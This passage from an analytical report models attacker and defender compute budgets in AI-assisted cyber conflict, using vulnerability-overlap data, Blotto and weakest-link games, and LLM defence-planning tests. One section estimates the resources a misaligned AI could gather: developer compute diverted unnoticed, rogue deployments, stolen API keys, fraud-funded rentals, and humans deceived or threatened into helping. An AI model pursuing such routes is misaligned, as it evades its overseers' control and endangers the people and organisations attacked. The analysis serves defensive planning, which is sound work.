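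These results are almost exactly what independent search would give. If the projects contained about 300 issues and each model had a 16% chance of finding each one, we would expect 101 issues to be found by only one model, 19 by two and one by all three. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, from how many they catch twice. The fit doesn't prove that the models search independently, since some issues are easier to find than others and the models didn't all find the same number. The true number of issues could well be higher than 300.

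With 300 issues that are all equally easy to find, a defender would need about 35 scans for each scan by the attacker to cut the chance of a missed issue to 10%. Each scan cost $22 with GLM-5.3, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $303 with Mythos, so 35 at the average price would cost about $4,000. This estimate is too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, as the tests by Simecek and colleagues suggest. On the other hand, it may be too high because it counts every issue, and only about a quarter of Echo's findings were still rated High or Critical after testing.

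The models' findings overlap much more in *HoF-Bench*. With a short security briefing on the code, all ten models found 21 of the 95 flaws, and all ten missed another 11. The published counts imply that when one model found a flaw, any other had at least a 66% chance of finding it too. But the researchers had pointed the models to the right files, and an AI system had originally discovered all the flaws, so these were flaws that AI is good at finding. Echo's test is probably the better guide to a search in which nobody knows where the flaws are.

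*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a conventional scanner, shows that one model's findings can vary from scan to scan. The model reliably found the flaws that Snyk's scanner also reports, but nearly half of its other findings appeared in only one of five scans. Some of those will have been false alarms. A defender who uses the same model as the attacker would therefore find the same obvious flaws, but could easily miss an unusual one.

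Defenders can find more flaws for less money by using several models. Simecek and colleagues found that 12 scans split among three cheap models turned up 70 flaws for $66, while four scans by the best single model turned up 65 for $128. Using several models doesn't help with flaws that only the attacker's model can find, which is a particular problem if the attacker is an AI that its developer has not released.

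Maintainers now commonly receive duplicate bug reports. Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system, said in April that the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day in about two years (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the list now received duplicates every day, which had never happened before. Different researchers often report the same AI-discovered bug on the same day, according to the kernel's new documentation, as reported in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*.

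More reports would produce more duplicates even if the tools had nothing in common. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of reports, so five times as many reports could mean about 25 times as many duplicates. Matching reports that arrive on the same day are better evidence that people use similar tools, but nobody has published the share of kernel reports that are duplicates.

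Tarreau's response is to give up embargoes, the periods in which developers keep a flaw secret while they repair it. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he calls them pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish the same flaw the next day. Greater overlap between the flaws each side finds helps a defender who repairs them quickly, but it also means that an attacker has probably found any the defender hasn't fixed.

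### When larger budgets on both sides favour defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides spend more. They measure effort in units that each produce one expected discovery, until no flaws are left. If the attacker spends A and the defender D, the expected number of flaws that only the attacker finds is:

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

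If there are ten flaws and each side puts in one unit of effort, the attacker finds an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. With five units each, the average rises to 2.5, and with ten it falls to zero because the defender has found every flaw. Extra effort by both sides favours the attacker at first, because the two sides tend to find different flaws, but later favours the defender, because few flaws remain to be missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is much more than twice as useful along the whole border as along half of it.

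The search formula gives the same pattern for the system with 100 flaws.

| Attacker's hours | Defender's hours to cut the attacker's chance to 10% | Ratio | Attacker's chance if the defender has equal hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 225,000 | 225 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 450,000 | 45 | Over 99% |
| 100,000 | 640,000 | 6.4 | Over 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 686,000 | 0.7 | 0.5% |

The defender never needs more than about 686,000 hours, because by then it has probably found every flaw. Breunig's rule sets the defender's budget too low in the first three rows and too high in the last. As before, equal budgets can favour either side, depending on how large the budgets are.

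The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so more searching by both sides would strongly favour attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe agree that this can be true when spending is low. They expect the advantage to shift to defenders only if defenders can find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new code adds more. Automated tools could bring that shift sooner by helping both sides find more of the same flaws, which favours the defender in their model.

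According to a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, faster testing helps defenders if it soon uses up the flaws that testers can find. If testers keep finding new ones at nearly the same rate, faster testing may just turn up more flaws for attackers to use and defenders to repair. By that standard, a more creative AI could be worse for defence than one that is only faster.

It is hard to tell how close real software is to running out of flaws. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) looked for signs of this in the rate of security repairs to three open-source projects. For two of them, Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of repairs rose and fell with the number of people making them, so a falling rate might only mean that fewer people were making repairs.

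AI scans are also ambiguous, because finding few flaws doesn't prove that few remain. Mythos identified 271 bugs for one release of Firefox but only one low-severity vulnerability in curl, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Curl has had years of careful auditing, so it could have seemed nearly free of flaws. But five months later, Stenberg, curl's lead developer, said good reports were still arriving as fast as ever.

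## What does it cost to protect many targets from an attacker that needs one?

An attacker can put its whole budget into one target of its choice, while a defender usually has many to protect. Concentrating on one target can make up for having a far smaller total budget.

In the contest formula introduced earlier, with both exponents and k set to 1, the attacker's chance of success is A/(A + D), where A is the attacker's spending and D is the spending that protects the target it attacks. Suppose the defender has 100 times the attacker's budget and spreads it evenly over 1,000 targets. The defender then spends a tenth of the attacker's budget on each target, so the attacker succeeds at the one it chooses about 91% of the time (1/1.1). If the same spending protects all 1,000 targets at once, the attacker faces all of it and succeeds about 1% of the time (1/101).

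Most defenders do some work that protects many targets at once and some that must be repeated for each target. A repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, and the central agent on the 30-machine network could change every firewall from one place. But someone has to read each company's logs and replace each company's factory passwords separately.

| Share of spending that protects every target | Defence at each target, as a multiple of the attacker's budget | Attacker's chance |
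|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 91% |
| 1% | 1.1 | 48% |
| 10% | 10.1 | 9% |
| All | 100 | 1% |

Moving 1% of the budget into shared work nearly halves the attacker's chance of success. That is probably too optimistic, because the calculation assumes that a dollar of shared work helps each target as much as a dollar spent on that target alone, and some weaknesses, such as one company's weak passwords, aren't fixed by repairing common software.

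The gap between divided and shared defence also depends on how much the defender gains from extra compute. If the defender's exponent is 0.2 instead of 1, and the attacker has 1 million tokens, the attacker succeeds 61% of the time against the divided defence and 28% against the shared one. Splitting the budget does little harm when extra compute adds little to the defence, unless each target's share falls below the minimum that a defensive task needs.

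### Colonel Blotto

The standard model of dividing forces is the Colonel Blotto game, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921. Two players each have a fixed budget to distribute over several battlefields, and neither sees the other's distribution before choosing. Whoever sends more to a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as many as possible. Both have to randomise, because an opponent who could predict a player's distribution could easily beat it.

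*The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008) reviews the solution for unequal budgets and extends it to players who can keep what they don't spend. In the original game, the weaker side has a budget of X_A, the stronger side has X_B, and they compete over n battlefields. If X_A/X_B is at least 2/n, the weaker side wins an average of n·X_A/(2X_B) battlefields in equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy.

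If one side has 100 times the other's resources and there are 1,000 battlefields, the weaker side wins five. It puts everything into about ten battlefields chosen at random, matches the stronger side's average allocation there, and wins half of them. If the battlefields are separate companies and the weaker side is the attacker, the defenders keep 995 of the 1,000, which most people would call a successful defence.

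In the model, players can divide their forces as finely as they like, which suits tokens better than agents. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) analyses a version with indivisible units. If a defender has 1,000 machines and 100 agents that can each watch only one machine at a time, at least 900 machines are unwatched at any moment.

### When one loss is enough

Five losses in 1,000 would be a disaster if any one of them gave the attacker everything it wanted. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) studied this case, in which the defender must hold every target and the attacker needs to win only one. They found that the defender's expected gain falls to zero when there are many targets, even if the defender has an advantage at each one.

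*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives the full result for a model in which neither side has a fixed budget. Each side pays for the force it uses, and both choose how much to use at the same time. Holding all n targets is worth v_D to the defender, and breaking at least one is worth v_A to the attacker. The chance of winning each target follows the simple contest formula, independently of the others.

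If v_D is at least (n − 1) times v_A, the defender protects every target equally and spends v_D/v_A times as much as the attacker. Its chance of holding them all is:

(v_D / (v_A + v_D))ⁿ

With four targets, v_D = 200 and v_A = 40, the defender spends about 16.1 on each target and the attacker about 3.2. The defender outspends the attacker five to one and wins any single target five times in six, but it holds all four only 48% of the time.

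Let v_D be the value to the defender of holding all n targets, and v_A the value to the attacker of breaking one. If v_D is less than (n − 1) times v_A, the defender can expect no gain after subtracting what it spends, and it sometimes gives up without spending anything. With 1,000 targets, the defender avoids this only if v_D is at least 999 times v_A.

In this equilibrium the attacker hits every target with equal force, because under the simple formula the first dollar spent against a target raises the chance of success more than the second. The attacker in the opening example could therefore do better than 91%. Putting a thousandth of its budget into each target would give it about a 1% chance at each and a 99.995% chance of winning at least one. Against the fully shared defence, spreading out wouldn't help, and its overall chance would stay at about 1%.

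But spreading tokens across many targets works only if very small attacks have a real chance of success, which is doubtful for hacking. An attacker that split 100 million tokens among 1,000 networks like The Last Ones would have 100,000 for each. That is far fewer than any model needed to finish The Last Ones, so the attacker would almost certainly fail to take over any of the networks.

Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, assume the opposite, that whichever side uses more force at a target always wins it. The attacker then strikes at most one target, chosen at random, with a random amount of force. In the equilibrium they construct, the defender also picks a random level of force and applies that same level at every target. A second, weaker attack would be wasted, because it could succeed only if the stronger one did too.

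The defender now has to value success n times as much as the attacker does, instead of n − 1 times, to expect any gain. The two models differ on whether the attacker should focus, but they give nearly the same result for how the defender's problem grows with the number of targets. In both models, the factor compares how much each side values success, so it isn't directly a ratio of budgets.

Kovenock and Roberson also show how backups help. In their calculation, a group of five interchangeable targets counts as a fifth of a target if the attacker must destroy all five to do any damage, while five targets that must all survive count as five. A defender can therefore reduce the attacker's advantage by arranging its systems so that they still work after losing any one part, without committing more resources than the attacker.

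Kovenock and colleagues tested both models on 96 students, who played for money with only four targets. Under the simple contest formula and the values in the example above, defenders spent an average of 19.4 tokens of play money per target, more than four times the attackers' 4.4, but the attackers still won 51% of the time.

The attackers also attacked one target or none 54% of the time, although their best strategy in theory was to attack all four. Excluding players who overspent wildly, those who attacked one target earned less than those who attacked all four, but the difference nearly disappears when everyone is included. AI attackers may not concentrate their effort in this way, so designers should let them decide how to divide it.

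### What each side can see

In all these games, the two sides choose at the same time. A real attacker can often look at the defences first, by scanning a network from outside. Suppose a defender can fully protect 500 of 1,000 targets, and the attacker can strike only one. If the attacker can't tell which targets are protected, the defender stops it half the time, but an attacker that can tell will always choose an unprotected target and get through.

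Kovenock and Roberson defend their assumption for cases in which defenders can hide their forces or move them quickly and at random. They also review models in which the defender moves first. In one, by Powell, the defender knows which of its targets are most vulnerable and wants to protect them, but doing so would show the attacker which ones they are.

An attacker may also know more about what the targets are worth. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) gives the weaker side this advantage. If the number of battlefields, n, is even and the weaker side has less than 2/n of the stronger side's budget, the stronger side can still guarantee at least an even result by matching its opponent's entire budget on each battlefield in the half it expects to be most valuable. A defender with 100 times the attacker's budget has this guarantee for any even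 number of targets below 200, but an even result would not be enough for a defender that must protect every target.

### Concentrating the defence

Defenders don't have to spread their budgets evenly, because some targets matter far more than others. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 targets could cause serious harm if compromised. A defender that puts its whole budget into those ten has ten times the attacker's budget for each, which cuts the attacker's chance of compromising any one of them from 91% to 9%.

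Defending only the ten important targets out of 1,000 leaves the other 990 undefended. This is sensible only if an attacker can't use those 990 to reach the ten. On a computer network an attacker often can, because an intruder can find login credentials on one machine that work on another.

A defender can also hold part of its budget in reserve until it detects an attack. Suppose it keeps half in reserve and spreads the other half over all 1,000 targets. An unnoticed attack then succeeds about 95% of the time, slightly more often than before. If the defender notices the attack in time and sends the whole reserve to the right target, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. The attacker's overall chance of success is about 11% if the defender has a 90% chance of noticing, and about 49% if it has a 50% chance.

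A defender can move compute easily, since it can leave tokens unspent and start new agents wherever it needs them. Passwords, permission to act and knowledge of the network are harder to move. Noticing the attack may not be enough, since one defender in *Synthetic APTs* noticed quickly and still lost every machine.

An attacker can also try to draw the reserve away with false alarms. If the defender must divide its reserve equally among 50 alarms, only one of them real, the real attack succeeds about 49% of the time even though the defender noticed it. A reserve is therefore effective only if the defender can tell which alarms are serious.

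### Finding the weak target

Defences vary, so an attacker can gain a lot by looking for a badly protected target, but looking takes time and tokens and can expose the attacker. Suppose one target in 100 is weak, and each time the attacker examines a target there is a 1% chance that defenders notice and stop it for good. The attacker then has about a 50% chance of finding a weak target before being stopped. That chance falls to 8% if the risk of being stopped is 10% per target, and rises to 91% if the risk is 0.1%.

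These figures are invented, and none of the exercises described earlier measured how likely each probe was to expose the attacker. The risk of exposure is probably small when an attacker scans from outside, since companies see a lot of harmless scanning and may not share what they notice. It should be higher inside a network, where a defender can cut off a suspicious machine.

*Tactics of Attack and Defense in Physical and Digital Environments* lists the choice of time, place and method among the advantages a weaker side gets just by attacking. It argues that defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection, removes much of this advantage. Layers would also make searching for a weak point riskier, because an attacker has to get through one layer before it can learn how weak the next is.

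### How well language models divide a defence budget

AI systems that defend many targets have to decide where to spend their budget. Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on this decision. Each model received seven attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take from a starting point to a target. The smallest had six points and two routes to the target, and the largest had 30 points and 44 routes. The model had to choose security measures that fit each of three or four budgets.

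Malacaria and Zhang scored each plan by the attacker's chance of success along its best remaining route, so the attacker in effect saw the defence before choosing. They used an optimisation program to calculate the best possible plans for comparison. The models came close to these on the four simpler graphs but fell clearly short on the three more complex ones. They generally did better than two simple rules, buying the most effective measures wherever they applied or buying those that covered the most steps.

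Some of the shortfall may be because the models saw only high, medium or low ratings for each measure, while the optimisation program used numbers. Those numbers were assumptions, so the "best" plan is the best only within the researchers' model of the problem.

The models were much less reliable as judges of other plans. The researchers built deliberately bad plans that still used at least 80% of the money. On a scale from 1 to 6, a panel of the same four models gave these plans an average of 1.8. When the researchers labelled a bad plan "optimal defender", its average rose to 3.4. When a different prompt asked for numerical scores, the mislabelled plan scored higher than the real optimum 71% of the time. Newer models have since overtaken the judges, which included ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Still, a defender that lets a model choose between plans should remove any labels that praise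 them.

A defender with a good map of its network may not need a language model for this decision. Malacaria and Zhang report that a purpose-built program can usually find the best plan for a graph of 20,000 points in less than four minutes. All four language models could write programs that found the best plan, but those programs were slower, and two of them ran out of time on some of the larger graphs.

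Each graph had only one final target, so the study tests how well models protect many routes to one target. The attacker has an advantage similar to that of one choosing among many targets, since it needs only one open route, but the models never had to weigh one organisation's safety against another's. The defence also stayed fixed once the attack began, so the results don't show how well a model would manage resources held in reserve.

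### An exercise with several targets

Most of the exercises described earlier gave the attacker a single network to attack. With equal budgets, the simple formula gives the attacker a 50% chance of success in such an exercise. If the defender divides the same budget evenly across ten networks, it has a tenth of the attacker's budget on each, and the formula gives an attacker that concentrates on one network a 91% chance. The contest looks even in the single-network exercise because the attacker has no choice of target.

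A better design would have the attacker choose among several targets while the defender protects them all with one total budget. The defender should be able to divide that budget, share work between targets or keep some in reserve. The attacker should be able to examine the targets before choosing, at the risk of being detected.

The collegiate competition came close to this, but each team defended only itself, and nobody reported how the attackers divided their effort. A new exercise should record how much effort the attacker put into each target, including those it examined but did not attack.

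The targets should also be as separate as they would be in reality. A company's security team may control all its machines, as the central agent on the 30-machine network did, but no defender has that much control over 30 different companies. If the targets represent separate organisations, each needs its own passwords and rules about who may change what.

Organisers could then measure how much defensive work carries over between targets by running the exercise with one, three, ten and 30 targets. They would keep the attacker's budget fixed and find the total defence budget at which the attacker succeeds half the time. If that budget hardly rises with the number of targets, most of the work protects all of them, whereas a rise of about thirtyfold between one target and 30 means the work has to be done separately for each. The test would need many runs for each number of targets, but it would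 replace the least certain assumption in the opening example with a measurement.

The scoring should distinguish between losing one target and losing many, because whether an attacker that takes one of 30 companies has succeeded depends on whether it needed only one or most of them. Organisers can report both the number of targets lost and how often the attacker took at least one, so that readers can use the measure that fits the conflict they have in mind.

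## How large a budget would a misaligned AI and its opponents have?

The previous section's example of a defender with 100 times the attacker's budget was hypothetical. The budget advantage of a misaligned AI's opponents would depend mainly on where the AI got its computing power. It might use its developer's computers without anyone noticing, run a copy of itself on stolen or rented machines, or work through people and companies that pay its bills.

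### Converting chips into dollars and tokens

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip's value on this scale is its peak number of 8-bit calculations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100 chip (Epoch AI, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026). Comparing this capacity with the budgets in earlier sections requires a price and a number of tokens per chip, both of which can only be estimated roughly.

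OpenAI's cloud spending gives an estimate of the price of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its capacity grew from about 400,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000, so each H100-equivalent cost roughly $2 an hour. Rental prices had risen by about 30% by May 2026, so $2.50 an hour, or $60 a day, is a reasonable recent figure.

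Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI generated about 19 trillion tokens a day on 480,000 H100-equivalents, or about 40 million a day on each, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower. The estimate covers only text that models write. The budgets in earlier sections also include text that agents reread, which takes much less compute to process, so one H100-equivalent could probably supply more than 40 million tokens a day toward those budgets. Even at 40 million a day, it could supply the 73 million tokens of GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on Zero Energy in under two days.

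### On the developer's own computers

The largest supply of compute within an AI's reach is the one it already runs on. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million and Anthropic about 1.19 million.

A misaligned AI could use only the computing capacity it could divert unnoticed. A thousandth of OpenAI's capacity would be about 1,700 H100-equivalents, which could generate 70 billion tokens a day and would cost about $100,000 a day to rent, or about $3 million a month. That much computing would be enough for more than 900 attacks a day of the size that GPT-6.2 Astra needed on Zero Energy. But the thousandth is a guess, because nobody has published how much computing a developer could lose without noticing.

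The closest evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months. The report gives no budget in chips or days, and METR acknowledges that companies could redact information or silently withdraw from the exercise.

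An AI might not need to start extra copies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from inside a test that OpenAI had approved. In a case like that, the approved task's allowance limits the attack, and no computing capacity goes missing. OpenAI publicly identified its models as the attackers ten days after the attack began. Quiet preparation could last much longer if there were no victim to report it.

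### How many copies could run?

People often describe an AI's resources as a number of copies. The best-known estimate comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He argued that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, and that these copies could defeat humanity if they coordinated, even if they were no smarter than people.

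Karnofsky assumed that training a human-level AI would take 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. He adapted both figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra, choosing ones that fitted human-level AI arriving around 2036.

An estimate based on actual hardware is smaller. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit calculations a second at its peak, so OpenAI's computers at the end of 2025 could do about 3.4 × 10²¹. If each copy needs as much computation as Karnofsky assumes, that would support 34 million copies at once. Chips running language models fall well short of their peak. Epoch AI assumes they reach 5% to 30% of it, which leaves roughly 2 to 10 million copies. Karnofsky's estimate is so much larger because his training run would have occupied all of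 OpenAI's computers for about nine years at full speed.

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate used tokens instead. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, a working day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day would match 80 million people. But on METR's software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do an hour of human work, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. This estimate covers only the 480,000 H100-equivalents that ran OpenAI's models. On the same assumptions, all of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would support about 25 million.

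Other forecasts fall in or near this range. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that by about 2027 a developer's training computers could run millions of copies of a model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the chips that can be produced worldwide from 2025 to 2027, running the most capable current models, could supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. A developer with a tenth of those chips would have the equivalent of 14 to 70 million employees. Karnofsky's several hundred million therefore looks more like a figure for the whole industry in 2027 than for one developer.

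All these estimates measure hours or tokens of work on tasks that AI can do, not numbers of capable people. They also cover a developer's full capacity. A misaligned AI that had to use only a thousandth of OpenAI's 2025 capacity to stay hidden would have the equivalent of about 25,000 workers by Epoch AI's measure.

### On stolen or rented machines

To run itself elsewhere, an AI would have to copy its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, off its developer's computers. It could instead steal a key to a model that a provider sells access to over the internet, but the provider would still control the refusals and filters and could cancel the key.

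Theft of this kind already happens. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud machine in March 2026. A flaw in the AI-written software disabled the login page, which left the machine open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and targeted the key to METR's account for public models. The security company GajShield puts the stolen credits at about 600,000, presumably in dollars. At the $85 that AISI paid per 100 million tokens, $600,000 would buy about 700 billion tokens, enough for about 7,000 attempts at The Last Ones. The thief was probably a person, but an AI could steal a key in the same way.

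Rented machines last longer, as long as the payments go through and the owner doesn't close the account. Money is the main limit. One million dollars rents about 46 H100-equivalents for a year. That is a small operation, but it could generate nearly 2 billion tokens a day.

In its 2024 analysis *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, METR calculated that escaped AI agents would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market in business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. It found no decisive barrier to such agents multiplying on a large scale, since they could buy chips through shell companies and spread them over many hidden sites. At current prices, $300 million would rent about 14,000 H100-equivalents for a year. This estimate assumes that the fraud succeeds, and the AI would have to compete with human criminals and avoid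 the police throughout.

### Through people or companies that pay

An AI could also get computing power legally, with people's help. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could rent servers for an AI. To outsiders, this might look like a firm running financial trading software. The allies could be willing, or the AI could deceive or threaten them. A business that pays to run its own AI, without knowing what else the AI does, would be just as useful to it.

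The backers' money and the supply of chips limit this budget. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for one data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second, so capacity on a developer's scale costs billions. An AI with $1 billion a year could rent about 46,000 H100-equivalents at $2.50 an hour. The arrangement could go on for years because it would look like ordinary business. Nobody has measured how long discovery would take, and there is no confirmed case of this size.

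### How this compares with human attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of human attacker by staff, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels. The last column below converts each level's budget into runs of 100 million tokens, using AISI's figure of $85 per run.

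| Attacker | Staff | Time | Money, up to | 100-million-token runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 | 12 |
| Opportunistic professional | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | 120 |
| Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million | 12,000 |
| Leading state agency, standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million | 120,000 |
| Leading state agency, top priority | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 12 million |

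The $3 million that a thousandth of OpenAI's computers would be worth over a month falls between the budgets of a crime syndicate and a standard state operation. But an AI pays no salaries and can turn nearly all its money into work. It also lacks things that money can't quickly buy, such as spies, physical operations, and the infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades, all of which RAND's top level includes.

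People may be the easiest of these to acquire. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated attacks through people, including careless employees, as highly feasible at all five levels. Their ratings were about stealing AI companies' research secrets, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an AI could recruit helpers.

### What the defenders have

No published figure gives the amount a typical organisation spends on AI for defence, but the *BlueSTAR* calculation described earlier suggests a range for one network. Having Claude Opus 4.7 read every log entry would cost about $100,000 a day. Filtering the logs first would cut that to about $5 a day at the same price per token. Few companies would choose the first option, which would require about the same budget as that of an AI that had diverted a thousandth of OpenAI's computers.

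The best figures for a sector or a shared body of software are the AI companies' commitments. Anthropic's $100 million in credits for Project Glasswing comes to about $500,000 for each of roughly 200 organisations, if all the invited organisations joined. OpenAI's $1 billion for water utilities and community banks is larger, but not all of it is for compute. Neither sum includes what the organisations spend themselves, and nobody seems to have added that up for any sector.

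More is known about the world's total AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which 12 to 16 million were running. The five developers with the most computing power used less than half of the running capacity. Much of the rest was used for work unrelated to chatbots or agents, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

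Everyone else would have about 8,000 times as much computing capacity as an AI that controlled a thousandth of OpenAI's computers, but only about seven times as much as one that controlled all of them. That advantage may shrink. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's capacity and grow a third faster than the world as a whole. Their share doubles in two and a half years, and the rest of the world goes from having four times their capacity to one and a half times.

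Some of the remaining computers might not help the defenders either. Cloud companies run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, using capacity equal to roughly another quarter of each developer's total. Defenders couldn't rely on that capacity if the misaligned AI were one of those models. Karnofsky also imagines that AIs all over the world might side with the attacker, which would leave hardly any defending AI, however many chips people owned.

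### How much of the total reaches the target

Owning more computers doesn't help the organisation under attack unless someone uses them to defend it. The effective budget is what protects the target while it still matters:

effective budget = T × s × r

Here T is the defenders' total budget, s is the share they assign to defence, and r is the share of that defence budget that reaches the target in time. Suppose the defenders have 1,000 times the attacker's budget, assign 1% of it to defence, and get 1% of that to the target in time. The target then has 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1 times the attacker's budget. Under the simple contest formula used earlier, the attacker would succeed 91% of the time.

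The table applies the same two shares to the attackers described above. It assumes that the world has 14 million H100-equivalents running and that each attacker uses all its compute on one target.

| Attacker's source of compute | H100-equivalents | Everyone else's, as a multiple | Defence at the target, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a year in rent | 46 | 300,000 | 30 |
| A thousandth of OpenAI's computers | 1,700 | 8,000 | 0.8 |
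| $300 million a year from fraud | 14,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| $1 billion a year from backers | 46,000 | 300 | 0.03 |
| All of OpenAI's computers | 1.7 million | 7 | 0.0007 |

The two shares wouldn't stay at 1% in every row. If an AI openly seized all of OpenAI's computers, governments and companies would surely assign far more than 1% of their own computers to stopping it. But even if they assigned half, and got half of those to the right place, the defence would have less than twice the attacker's compute. Against the small renter, the defenders could be slow and inattentive and still have plenty of compute.

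Two companies' spending gives a little evidence about s. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic was spending about $6 billion a quarter on compute by mid-2026. At that rate, the whole $100 million for Glasswing is about 0.4% of a year's compute spending. OpenAI's $1 billion is 2% of the $50 billion it planned to spend on compute in 2026, though only part of the $1 billion pays for compute. So 1% of compute spending is a reasonable guess for what these two companies give to other people's defence. This leaves out what customers buy for themselves. Epoch AI also found that five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so defenders might be able to raise s quickly in an emergency. But these companies rent out much of their compute and would have to take it back from customers.

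The share that arrives in time, r, is harder to estimate, and delay alone can make it very small. If an attacker prepares for 30 days and the defender spends evenly over those days, but nobody directs the spending at the right target until the last day, r is at most about 3%. For a particular source of help, r can be zero. This was true of OpenAI's trusted access programme, because Hugging Face joined it only after the break-in. Work that protects many targets at once has a much higher r.

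### Which figures are measurements

Very few of these numbers are direct measurements. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI worked out the number of chips from that. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI had to guess how Google divides its computers between AI research and other work, so its estimate ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The fraud and backer budgets are calculations from assumed incomes.

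The number of tokens per chip is also an estimate, and it goes out of date quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much as its raw computing power, mainly because newer chips suit that work better. A count of H100-equivalents doesn't reflect this difference. But according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a check with the model Kimi K3 found that one leading chip delivered only about half the output that Li's measure predicted.

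Nobody has published a measurement of the share of a developer's computers that an AI could use unnoticed, how long it could keep using them, or what s and r would be in a real conflict. These gaps matter far more than the uncertainty about chips, since the world's running capacity is known to within about a third. If s and r could each be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, a defender with a thousandfold advantage could have a budget at the target of anywhere from a thousandth of the attacker's to ten times the attacker's.

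## Should an exercise use equal budgets, realistic ones or a range?

Because real budgets are so uncertain, the designer of an exercise has to decide whether to give both sides the same budget, base each side's budget on an estimate of what it would really have, or test many combinations of budgets.

### The case for equal budgets

The main argument for equal budgets is that they isolate skill. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies this idea to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Every defence gets the same tasks with the same hidden instructions, because comparing them wouldn't be meaningful if one faced a stronger attack than another.

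Equal budgets are better for ranking models within one role than for deciding which role has the advantage, because attackers and defenders have different jobs. If two defenders get the same resources against the same attacker and one loses less often, it is probably the better defender. If an attacker beats a defender 60% of the time on equal budgets, the attacker may be more skilled, or the designer may have given it the easier job.

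Even a ranking can depend on the size of the budgets. When Malacaria and Zhang had language models grade network defence plans from 1 to 6, the mathematically best plan scored 5.43 at a moderate budget, compared with 4.82 for the next best. At the next budget up, it scored 4.75, slightly behind the 4.79 for ChatGPT's plan. The researchers suggest that almost any sensible plan works when money is plentiful, and that a tight budget leaves too few options for plans to differ much. The judges were easily misled, so the scores are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible. A designer can run a short pilot to find a budget at which neither side wins nearly every time.

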